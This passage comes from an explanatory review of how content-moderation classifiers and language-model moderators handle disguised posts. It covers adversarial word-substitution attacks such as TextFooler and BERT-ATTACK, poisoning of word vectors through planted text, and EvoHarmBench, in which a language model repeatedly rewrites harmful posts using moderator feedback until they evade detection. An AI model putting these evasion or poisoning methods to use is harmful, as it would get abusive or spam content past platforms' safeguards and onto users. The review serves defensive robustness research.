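Most of H-Net's advantage comes from capitals, which a classifier can remove by lower-casing the text. On the other three alterations, it leads by an average of only 1.3 points, and it does slightly worse on spaced-out letters.

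Later designs have made little progress on this test. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) raised the average of a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net from 30.8 to 31.6 percent. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), a new byte-level model averaged 29.0 percent over clean and altered text, against 27.7 percent for an ordinary transformer.

Large existing models can also be converted to read bytes. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B with the 256 possible bytes and some special symbols, then continued its training. On English tasks such as inserting or swapping letters, its score rose from 75.2 to 84.0 percent when it answered directly. When both versions could reason first, the gap shrank to 91.2 against 89.4 percent. The researchers didn't test misspelled input. The converted model lost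 four to six points on some general tests and produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed, because it needs a separate step for every byte. These are serious drawbacks for a platform that has to check every post.

### Models that read pictures of text

A pixel-based model processes text as an image cut into small patches, so a Latin a and a Cyrillic а should produce nearly the same input.

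In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared such a model, PIXEL, with BERT and RoBERTa. They trained all three on 24,000 clean sentences from film reviews, then added simulated typing errors to the test sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Typo rate | PIXEL | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| 10% | 85.1 | 87.5 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 81.7 | 84.2 | 89.0 |
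| 40% | 82.6 | 73.5 | 86.1 |

PIXEL's score fell by far the least as typos increased, but it started so low that it beat BERT only at the highest typo rate and never beat RoBERTa. It also needs many labeled examples. With 2,000 training sentences, PIXEL averaged 65.9 percent and BERT 89.9 percent. Even with 24,000, two of ten PIXEL runs ended below 70 percent. A team with only 5,000 labeled posts would probably do better with BERT and repair rules.

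Pixel models should cope best with look-alike characters. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) reports that a pixel model lost about half as much accuracy as a text model when a program replaced characters in film reviews. In *MIXAR* (2026), Hu, Tai and colleagues tested a pixel model that also writes text. When they replaced a fifth of the letters in simple reading questions with look-alikes, the accuracy of the largest version of MIXAR fell from 34.6 to 11.4 percent. Two text models scored 8.0 and 4.2 percent on the altered questions.

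MIXAR thus lost two thirds of its accuracy to changes that most readers would barely notice. Hu and colleagues had limited the look-alikes to characters that their own fonts draw convincingly, and accuracy also dropped sharply with look-alikes from fonts that the model hadn't seen in training. A platform would have to choose one font for its classifier, while its users read the same post in whatever font their phones display.

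## Substituted words, adaptive attackers and provable guarantees

A poster can also ask for likes without using the word "like", for example by writing "show some love" instead of "like this". Every word is spelled correctly, so a repair rule has nothing to fix. Vectors built from spelling don't help either. CW2V gives "love" a moderate similarity to "like" because the two words are two edits apart, but "hike" is only one edit from "like" and therefore more similar.

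Vectors learned from neighboring words are more useful here, because people use "like" and "love" in similar sentences. But in "show some love", two thirds of the average comes from "show" and "some", which occur in all kinds of posts. A classifier can learn the whole phrase from labeled examples, though posters can then switch to another, such as "smash that heart".

### Replacing words until the verdict changes

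*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that automates this kind of evasion and needs only scores from the classifier. It first ranks the words by influence, deleting each in turn and measuring how much the score for the correct label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up to 50 words with similar vectors, discards those that are a different part of speech or change the vector of the whole sentence too much, and tries the rest. If a replacement changes the classifier's label, the program stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

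TextFooler replaced about one word in six in single sentences from film reviews, which reduced the accuracy of BERT, then the state of the art, from 86.0 to 11.5 percent. On reviews of businesses, BERT's accuracy fell from 97.0 to 6.6 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether such replacements keep the meaning. In Jin and colleagues' own check, people gave the original and altered film sentences the same label in 92 percent of cases. But the program also replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed a stricter test, in which people rate how far they agree that the change preserves the meaning, and the average must be at least 4 on a five-point scale. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowd workers who were asked a similar question tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning.

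*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used methods produce many invalid replacements. Their filters miss these because a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence, words with similar vectors can differ in meaning, and the usual grammar checker overlooks most wrong verb forms. *Double Perturbation* (2021) is more favorable to substitution. Its annotators saw the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap in 85 percent of original sentences, and in 71 percent of sentences that a program had already modified to make them vulnerable.

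Part of the disagreement comes from applying different tests, since a reworded film review can change its meaning and still be negative. Reworded engagement bait works if readers still know what to do. A strict judge would reject "show some love" as a synonym for "like this", yet it works as bait. "Enjoy this" is closer to a dictionary synonym but is no longer a request. The disputed success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often posters would succeed, because people who write their own bait can use any wording that works.

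### One code for all synonyms

Jones and colleagues gave words with similar spellings the same token. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, did the same for words with similar meanings. Their program assigns codes to the vocabulary, from the most to the least frequent word. A word without a code takes the code of its closest synonym that has one, or becomes its own code if none does. The program then gives that code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one. If "share" comes first, "repost" may take its code, and "please share" and "please repost" then become the same input.

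The program considers at most ten synonyms per word, all within a fixed distance of it. It uses vectors that earlier researchers had adjusted to separate opposites, because "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences and would otherwise have similar vectors. A smaller distance misses synonyms, while a larger one merges words that mean different things. Wang and colleagues reported that, with the settings they chose, accuracy on unaltered text was almost the same as without the codes.

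Giving synonyms the same code could hurt a bait filter more. "Like" and "enjoy" are close in meaning, but on Facebook "like" is also the name of a button. If the two words have the same code, the filter can't distinguish "Like this photo" from "Enjoy this photo", and only the first is bait. A chain of synonyms can also give "divide" the same code as "share", because both are linked to "split". The method also encodes one word at a time, so even if "love" has the same code as "like", "show some love" only becomes "show some like".

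### Random edits and deliberate searches

The Facebook study picked its perturbations at random, so it measured average performance over many altered versions. In a worst-case test, a post counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gets every permitted version right.

A classifier can do very well on average and still fail the worst-case test. If it recognizes 99 percent of the disguised versions of a bait post, it will score about 99 percent on a random sample of them. But an adaptive attacker, who keeps revising the text in response to what the filter does, needs only one version that gets through. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding one within 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 300.

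Jin and colleagues measured part of this difference with BERT. They replaced the same share of words in two conditions, choosing the words at random in one and by influence in the other. The table shows BERT's accuracy after the replacements.

| Task | Unaltered | Random words | Influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

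The random condition was still harsher than a true average, because the program searched for a damaging replacement once it had picked a word.

An attacker who can't see a platform's scores could practice on another model and hope that the altered text also fools the platform. This worked only sometimes in the TextFooler study. When Jin and colleagues gave film reviews that had fooled one model to the study's other two models, those models still classified 75 to 90 percent of them correctly.

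### Attacks on misinformation filters

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, tested classifiers on tasks closer to content moderation. Their benchmark, BODEGA, has four tasks: recognizing articles from highly partisan news sources, propaganda in single sentences, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and rumors in Twitter threads. On about 400 texts per task, they used eight attack programs to try to change the verdicts of four classifiers: a small recurrent network, BERT, and two sizes of Google's language model Gemma. They tested each combination with two goals for the attacker, which made 256 experiments.

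The programs could submit any number of versions and received the classifier's score for each. The table shows the share of verdicts that three of the programs changed, averaged over the four classifiers. BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and DeepWordBug makes small changes to characters.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | Versions BERT-ATTACK tried per text |
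|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 90% | 77% | 33% | 910 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 72% | 26% | 76 |
| Fact checking | 83% | 70% | 31% | 153 |
| Rumors | 62% | 46% | 19% | 860 |

Both word-based programs changed more than twice as many verdicts as DeepWordBug, although DeepWordBug's texts stayed closer to the originals. A filter that withstands misspellings could therefore still be easy to evade by substituting words.

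Some of these successes are not real evasions. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 best-rated examples for each of the four tasks from BERT-ATTACK's attempts on the recurrent network. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Thirteen of those came from the rumor and fact-checking tasks. In one, BERT-ATTACK changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false. Such changes in meaning are probably more common among lower-rated examples.

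To compare attacks, the researchers scored each successful example between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the original in meaning and characters, and gave each failure a 0. They also ran a version of the test that targeted only misinformation the classifier had caught, which matches the situation of someone posting bait, who gains nothing if an ordinary post gets flagged. Restricting the targets raised the best average score against BERT from 0.20 to 0.39 on rumors but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.41 on fact checking, so a platform has to test for the direction of misclassification it cares about.

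A larger model was not reliably safer. On fact checking, the best attack scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma and 0.41 against BERT, even though Gemma was more accurate on unaltered text. On partisan news, the best attack scored 0.31 against Gemma and 0.57 against BERT.

The figure of 76 attempts per propaganda sentence is the most relevant to bait, which is also short. But platforms don't show posters a score. Posters can only see how many people a post reaches, which depends on much besides the filter, so they would learn far less from 76 trial posts than from 76 scores. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that regulation such as the EU's Digital Services Act might force platforms to disclose more. They suggested using such classifiers to decide which posts human moderators look at first, not to make the final decision.

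### Training on altered text

In adversarial training, a program alters some of the training texts, often searching for versions that fool the current classifier. The developers then retrain the classifier with these versions added under their correct labels. Jin and colleagues tried this with TextFooler's output. It raised BERT's accuracy on film sentences under a new attack from 11.5 to 18.7 percent, and the share of words the attacker had to replace from 17 to 21 percent. In the Facebook study, training FastText's vectors partly on altered posts had also done little.

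The number of possible versions is a major obstacle. If every word has eight permitted replacements, a text with n replaceable words has 9ⁿ versions. "Please like and share" has 729 if "and" stays fixed, few enough to check one by one. A text with 20 replaceable words has about 12 quintillion. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) calculated a median of 10³¹ versions for film reviews, so any training set contains almost none of them. Adding altered reviews to the training data raised accuracy under attack from 8 to 35 percent.

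Developers also have to know in advance which alterations to train on. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) adds that training against every known attack would leave the model with too little information about ordinary text.

### Proving that no replacement works

A certificate replaces sampling with a program's proof that no combination of permitted changes alters the classifier's verdict on a given text. It requires a precise set of permitted changes, such as replacing any word with one from a fixed list. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds. An attacker who makes only permitted changes can't push accuracy below that figure, however many versions they try. The guarantee doesn't cover replacing a word with a phrase such as "show some love" if the list only allows one word to replace another.

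Jones and colleagues' spelling clusters make the proof simple, because a post usually has few enough possible token sequences to test them all. If three words in a post can each become one of two tokens, eight runs cover every sequence. Synonym codes would provide a similar guarantee if all permitted replacements for a word had the same code. Wang and colleagues' program doesn't ensure this, because two close synonyms can each take a code from a different word.

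Jia and colleagues used a method that works without clusters, called interval bound propagation. Instead of following one vector through the classifier, it follows the range in which each number can lie. Suppose that a poster may replace "like" with "love" and "share" with "spread", and that these have the made-up vectors (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1). The simple classifier from the first section then has these ranges:

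| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| please | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| like or love | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| and | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| share or spread | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.175 to 0.25 |

The first number has a weight of 4 and the second a weight of −1, so the sum is lowest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest. This gives a lower bound of z = 4 × 0.5 − 0.25 − 1.6 = 0.15, so the score is at least 0.537. At a threshold of 0.5, this proves that all four versions of the post count as bait, and none of them has to be tested.

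The bound is slightly too low because the calculation combined the first number of "spread" with the second number of "share", and no word has that vector. The lowest score of any real version is 0.544, for "Please love and spread". At a threshold of 0.54, the proof would fail even though the classifier catches all four versions.

In a network with several layers, the program repeats the calculation for each layer, and the error grows. Jia and colleagues kept it small by training their networks to minimize

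(1 − κ) · loss + κ · bound,

where the bound is the highest loss that the intervals allow and κ sets its weight. Accuracy on film reviews under attack rose to 75 percent. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it was also 75 percent, against 71 percent with altered training data and 41 percent with ordinary training. These results come from a program that searched for damaging replacements, so the certified accuracy can only be equal or lower. One of the networks averaged word vectors, much like the classifiers in the Facebook study, so the method could suit a small bait filter.

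Interval bound propagation doesn't suit BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to prove anything.

### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the labels a classifier assigns. SAFER, a 2020 method of this kind, makes many copies of a post, replaces words in each with random synonyms, and takes the majority label. The proof relies on the overlap between lists of synonyms. Suppose "share" and "spread" can each be replaced by any of ten words, and eight of those words are the same. Replacing "share" with "spread" then changes the vote by at most 20 percentage points. If 85 percent of the original post's random copies are classified as bait, at least 65 percent of the altered post's copies are too, so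 the majority label stays the same.

After two such replacements, the limit is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or 36 points. Only 49 percent of the vote is then certain, so the proof fails. The program also has to estimate the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each post requires many runs of the classifier.

Randomly replacing words can also make ordinary posts harder to classify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER provided some robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 96 to 82 percent, because SAFER's word lists connect many unrelated words. The paper promotes a rival method and reports its certified accuracy as 90.6 percent on business reviews and 76.5 percent on film reviews.

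### Certifying a number of edits

For misspellings, a natural choice is to permit every change within a certain edit distance. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used intervals to certify classifiers against replaced characters. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they change the length of the text. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) presented the first method that covers all three kinds of change without random sampling.

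It limits how quickly the score can change. Let g be the classifier's lead, meaning the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. If one edit changes g by at most G, the verdict is safe for up to

⌊g / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With g = 2.6 and G = 1, the verdict withstands any two edits. The researchers used a small convolutional network that reads single characters. They calculated how strongly each layer can amplify a change and divided its output by that amount, which keeps G at 1 or below. A certificate then takes a single run of the network. For a news item this took about a hundredth of a second, while trying every version with one edit took 29 seconds.

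For each of four tasks, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy for one edit. "Attacked" is the accuracy that remained after a search for damaging edits.

| Task | Unaltered | Attacked, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Attacked, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
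| Film reviews, full length | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The fake news result is impressive but comes from only 50 articles. On the other tasks, the proof often fails for texts where the search found no damaging edit. The true worst-case accuracy for two edits lies between the attacked and certified figures.

The certificates also cover very few edits, only one or two in an entire text. Swapping two letters takes two edits, so the strongest certificate in the table covers "sahre" only if the poster changes nothing else. "S.h.a.r.e" takes four edits, more than any of the certificates cover. Short texts were the hardest to certify. News items with a certificate averaged 259 characters and those without one averaged 228, while "Please like and share" has only 21.

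The guarantee also makes the classifier less accurate at ordinary classification. In a separate comparison on single sentences about films, ordinary training gave 86 to 89 percent accuracy but no certificates. Limiting G reduced accuracy to between 63 and 67 percent, compared with about 56 percent for always choosing the more common label. This is partly because a certificate requires the classifier to give the same label to "This is now funny" and "This is not funny", which are one edit apart.

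Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method doesn't cover BERT or other transformers, partly because these models use subword tokenizers. A standard transformer also has no overall limit on how much a small change in its input can change its output.

### Recognizing altered text

A platform could also try to detect altered posts. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, proposed a detector that works alongside an existing model. It ranks the words in a text by their influence on the model's verdict, hides the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far the vector for the whole text moves each time. A small neural network then uses the pattern of movements to decide whether the text was altered. On average, hiding a word moved the vector about twice as far in altered texts as in ordinary ones, with cosine distances of 0.028 and 0.014.

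Tuck and Verma tested the detector on film reviews, business reviews and news items, with two models and three attack programs. Half of the test texts were altered. The detector's accuracy averaged 93 percent for DeepWordBug, 89 percent for TextFooler and 83 percent for BERT-ATTACK. The lowest accuracy in any of the 18 combinations was 75.5 percent. The detector mostly worked on attacks that weren't in its training data, but it did poorly in one case. When trained on DeepWordBug's character edits, it had an F1 score of 0.94 on further edits of that kind but only 0.65 on BERT-ATTACK's replaced words.

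On a real feed, altered posts are much rarer than in this test. Suppose that 1 percent of a million posts are altered and that the detector classifies both kinds of post correctly 88.5 percent of the time, its overall average. It would then flag 8,850 altered posts and about 114,000 ordinary ones. The attack programs also tried to fool only the model, whereas an adaptive attacker would try to fool the detector too. And a poster who writes "show some love" from the start hasn't altered anything, so the post may lack the instability that the detector measures.

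### Planting text in the training data

An attacker can also target the word vectors before anyone trains a classifier on them. Word2vec and similar methods learn from public text that anyone can add to. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) worked out how the distances between vectors depend on how often words occur near each other. Their program calculates which co-occurrence counts would move a word's vector to a chosen place, then generates text that produces those counts. To keep a classifier from recognising "share" as a request, for example, an attacker might plant many posts that use the word among gardening terms.

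The attack worked even when the attacker had only a small sample of the training text and didn't know which model the victim used. It also affected systems built on the vectors. The researchers used it to make a résumé search engine rank a chosen résumé first for terms such as "iOS", and to hide company names from a program that looks for names in text. Filtering out implausible sentences didn't stop the attack, because the attack could generate text that looked about as natural as real posts. A filter strict enough to remove much of the planted text also removed most of the genuine text.

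Bhalerao and colleagues trained CW2V on 40,000 randomly chosen public posts, and random sampling offers some protection against planted posts. If an attacker plants 10,000 posts among a billion, a random sample of 40,000 contains 0.4 of them on average. A platform that trains on all posts to keep up with new slang is more exposed, because the planted posts could account for most occurrences of a rare or invented word and so largely determine its vector.

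## Language-model moderators on altered text

Platforms increasingly use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to moderate posts. X, for example, uses its model Grok to look for engagement bait. The platform sends the model a prompt containing the rule and the post, and the model returns a verdict. This method can work without labeled posts, and it takes word order into account. It also handles many misspellings that a word table cannot, but altered text still causes many wrong verdicts.

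### Putting the word back together

Much of these models' training text comes from the web, typos included. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested whether several models could give the standard form of unconventional spellings. Most models got every word right, and only one, with 2 billion parameters, scored below 90 percent.

The rest of the sentence also helps identify a scrambled word. Scrambling the inner letters makes "form" and "from" indistinguishable, but *Typoglycemia under the Hood* argues that few English words can be confused this way, and that those that can tend to occur in very different contexts. Scrambling did less damage than expected in the paper's tests with BERT.

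The tokenizer still breaks a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces, so the model has to reassemble it internally. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave three models correctly spelled questions split into single characters, so "gas" became three tokens instead of one. At each layer, they compared the vector at every character with the model's stored vectors for whole tokens. They counted a word as recovered if its token was among the five best matches anywhere in the text. The ranges in the table cover four sets of questions.

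| Model | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Words recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 4 to 8 | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2 to 9 | 51% to 55% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31 to 36 | 56% to 71% |

The models depend on these recovered words. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed them from the internal vectors from an early layer onward, but hardly changed when the removal began in a late layer. How early a model recovers words may matter more than how many it recovers, since Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, and only about a quarter of Llama's recovered words appeared in the early layers. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace the differences between model families to any single design feature.

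A misspelling is harder to undo because some of the letters are wrong, missing or out of order. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that models direct more attention to a word's own pieces as its letters become more scrambled. A moderator therefore has to decipher a disguised post before applying any rule to it, and can make a mistake at either step.

### Disguised Chinese characters

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Chinese text. Many Chinese characters consist of simpler parts, so a writer can disguise 加 ("add") by writing its two parts separately, as 力口, or by using the similar-looking Japanese letters カロ. Readers have little trouble with either disguise. Two annotators shown 572 altered characters without any context identified the original 99 percent of the time.

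The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original and altered versions of 980 Chinese texts. Some texts were hostile or abusive, and others were harmless or too unclear to label as harmful. Each of the 176,916 comparisons kept everything except the text the same, including the model and the prompt.

When the texts were altered, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. The models kept 75.7 percent of their correct decisions on the originals. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, because the models had chosen the right one of four labels for only about half of the original texts, and because some wrong decisions became right. Out of every 100 decisions, about 12 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. Altering text makes the models'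 decisions less stable as well as less accurate, although some of these changes may be chance variation.

The effect depended on which words the researchers altered. "Key words" here are those that determine the label, such as an insult or the group it targets.

| Altered part | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Background words only | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Key words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
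| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

Altering the background reduced the models' correct decisions by almost a fifth, even though every key word was intact. A poster who disguises everything except "share" could therefore still have a better chance of escaping detection. False alarms rose by about 5 points whether the researchers altered the key words or the background. Wang and colleagues warned against treating unusual characters as a sign of harm, since dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are common in harmless posts.

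The researchers then tried two remedies on a smaller set of 157 texts. One was to warn the model in the prompt that the text might contain deliberate disguises, and the other was to show it the text as an image. The table gives the share of correct decisions that the models kept. The text tests covered all 12 models, and the image tests covered 10.

| Input | Characters split into parts | Parts replaced with foreign symbols |
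|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text, with warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image, with warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The warning improved results by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Images helped with foreign symbols, whose shapes resemble the parts they replace, but made split characters harder, so converting every post to an image would mostly replace one weakness with another.

The choice of model mattered far more. With foreign symbols in both the key words and the background, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 91.5 percent of its correct decisions on text, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7 percent, and Intern-S1-Pro, a Chinese model, kept 43.3 percent. The warning raised GPT-5.5's share to 76.8 percent, so it is worth including for some models.

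Each model also had to copy out the text it saw and state the intended message before giving a label. The first error appeared in the copy in 25 percent of cases, in the intended message in 12 percent, and only in the label in 33 percent. Stricter or looser matching rules change these shares considerably. Many of the labeling errors probably have little to do with the disguise, because the models often mislabeled the originals too. The labels are also debatable, since the two annotators often disagreed before settling on a final version.

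### Posts revised until they pass

*SinoGlyphBench* uses fixed alterations, whereas *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker that adapts to the moderator's responses. It started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them, sorted into 229 groups with similar messages and disguises. A language model then rewrote each group up to 12 times, using the moderator's verdicts and stated reasons to improve each new attempt. A rewrite counted as a success if it passed the moderator and another model judged that its harmful meaning was still recognizable.

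The seven leading models missed an average of 38.4 percent of the posts before any rewriting. After 12 rounds of rewriting, an average of 80.3 percent had escaped detection, ranging from 73.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8 percent for GLM 5.1. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. The average for small models was 91.2 percent.

Of the five categories, the two closest to engagement bait are spam (such as repeated or irrelevant comments) and advertising that directs readers elsewhere, often by giving contact details.

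| Moderators | Spam | Advertising | All five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, average | 78.0% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| Leading models, lowest | 61.7% | 79.2% | 73.0% |
| Small models, average | 82.9% | 86.0% | 91.2% |

Large models have only a small advantage in these two categories. Their overall lead comes mainly from abusive posts, where the rewrites succeeded 62.5 percent of the time against leading models and 95.3 percent against small ones. A model may recognize an insult from its tone even when the words are disguised, whereas an advertisement can look like an ordinary message.

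Jian and colleagues also trained three small models on 5,000 labeled posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful. The training lowered the overall success rate from 92.2 to 89.1 percent for one model but raised it slightly for the other two. In the spam and advertising categories, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in five of six comparisons. The labeled posts were a fixed set, so the rewriting program could search for disguises they didn't cover.

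Several features of the test make the moderators look weak. The posts had already evaded a filter, so they were unusually difficult. The prompts instructed the moderators to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient, and the advertising prompt allowed vague requests such as "message me" if they gave no contact details. The test also included no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

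The result also depends heavily on the rewriting model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, a different rewriting model succeeded only 39.9 percent of the time, barely more than the 37.1 percent of posts that Gemini missed without rewriting. GPT-5.5 succeeded as the rewriter 12.3 percent of the time, mainly because it refused most requests or produced harmless text. The 80.3 percent figure therefore applies to an attacker who has a capable, compliant model and detailed feedback, which a platform wouldn't normally give a poster.

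Rewrites developed against one of three leading moderators evaded the other two 49 to 55 percent of the time without further feedback. Those moderators had missed 32 to 37 percent of the original posts, so developing rewrites against a different model helped, but much less than direct feedback.

The model's judgment of readability is another weak point. People checked 272 rewrites that had passed moderation and that the model had judged recognizable, and they agreed with the model on 84 percent. They also recognized the harmful meaning in 128 of 166 rewrites that the model had judged unrecognizable, so the automatic score may well underestimate how often rewrites succeed. But the model saw the original next to each rewrite, which someone scrolling through a feed would not.

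Both studies used Chinese text, in which writers can disguise words in ways that English doesn't allow. Neither study tested requests for likes. Developers have since released newer versions of several of the models.

### Hate speech and scam messages

There is less evidence on how language models moderate altered English text. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three older models on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that each test one kind of hateful or harmless expression. Llama-3 missed about 8 percent of hateful sentences with added spaces and 6 percent of those with digits or symbols in place of letters. For the same two alterations, Mistral missed 33 and 27 percent, and Flan-T5 missed 25 and 22 percent.

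Llama-3 had a low miss rate, but it also flagged 94 percent of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it, so the low miss rate may partly reflect a tendency to flag anything that resembles hate. Mistral missed 39 percent of sentences with normally spelled slurs, so altered spelling wasn't its main problem.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) reports that older kinds of classifier for scam text messages failed almost completely when characters were heavily disguised, while small transformer models were affected far less. Changes to a message's structure hurt the transformers more than disguised characters did.

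The most detailed test of a filter in everyday use is Shukla, Chong and colleagues' *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). It examines AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that streamers on the live-video platform Twitch can use to filter their chats. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments to private test channels. At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful comments and blocked 16 percent of the harmless ones. On two datasets of indirectly expressed hate, it caught only 6 to 7 percent.

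AutoMod appears to rely mainly on individual words. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages that it had missed, it blocked all of them. They also had GPT-4o write educational or affirming sentences using 20 sensitive phrases, such as a statement that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of these at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear.

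To test altered spelling, the researchers had GPT-4o write sentences with 50 sensitive phrases, first unaltered and then in six altered forms.

| Change to the phrase | Messages blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| New spelling with the same sound | 42% |
| Added spaces | 22% |
| Added punctuation | 20% |
| Two or more methods | 14% |
| Some letters replaced with symbols | 4% |
| Letters reversed | 0% |

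The test used one sentence per phrase and method, so each message accounts for 2 percentage points. AutoMod still caught some very common slurs in every form except the reversed one, which people would also struggle to read. The repair rules from the Facebook study would miss many of these changes, because the published examples contain only a single space or dot.

Shukla and colleagues also gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on 10,000 unaltered comments. The language models performed better than AutoMod, but the researchers didn't test them on the altered phrases. The audit shows that a deployed filter can fail badly on altered text, but not how much better a language model would do.

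### The cost of checking every post

AutoMod must judge chat messages as people send them, which limits how much computation it can use. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a moderation model with 9 billion parameters, describes the same dilemma for platforms in general. A filter must either be fast, which limits its accuracy, or run after publication, when a post may already have done harm.

*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) measured the time and cost of checking one 1,000-byte message (about 1,000 English characters) with several language models. The last column of the table shows the daily cost for a hypothetical platform with a billion such posts a day.

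| Model | Time per message | Cost per message | Cost per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.9 seconds | $0.0000347 | $34,700 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 seconds | $0.00069 | $690,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.3 seconds | $0.00132 | $1.32 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 seconds | $0.00445 | $4.45 million |

These are 2025 prices for models that are no longer the newest, and a platform running its own model would have different costs. But the most expensive model cost 128 times as much as the cheapest, so the choice of model can determine whether a platform can afford to check every post.

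Longer prompts add to the delay. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared prompts that contained only the rules with prompts that also included labeled examples chosen to suit each post. The examples increased Gemma 4's time per post from 0.95 to 14.74 seconds, with little or no improvement over the best prompts without them. Examples of recent disguises might work better, but they would also slow the model down.

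Specialized models are a cheaper option. *BELLS-O* (2026), which compares systems that screen chatbot inputs and replies, found that three specialized models caught 93 to 95 percent of harmful inputs, wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of harmless ones, and took under a quarter of a second. gpt-oss-120b, a general model with 120 billion parameters, caught 93.5 percent but took 0.72 seconds. On different moderation tasks, *GMP* (2026) found that the most expensive models tended to perform best, but concluded that mid-sized ones can handle most routine traffic.

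The best specialized model in *BELLS-O* has 8 billion parameters, about 35,000 times as many as RETVec's encoder. A platform can save money by using a very small classifier to check every post and sending only the suspicious ones to a language model. If the classifier checks a billion posts and forwards a tenth of them, the bill for Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from $4.45 million to $445,000.

The language model can then catch only the posts that the small classifier forwards, however well it handles disguised words. By the earlier estimate for the larger FastText model, a classifier that forwards a tenth of ordinary posts would forward only 21 percent of altered bait, or 37 percent with the repair rules.

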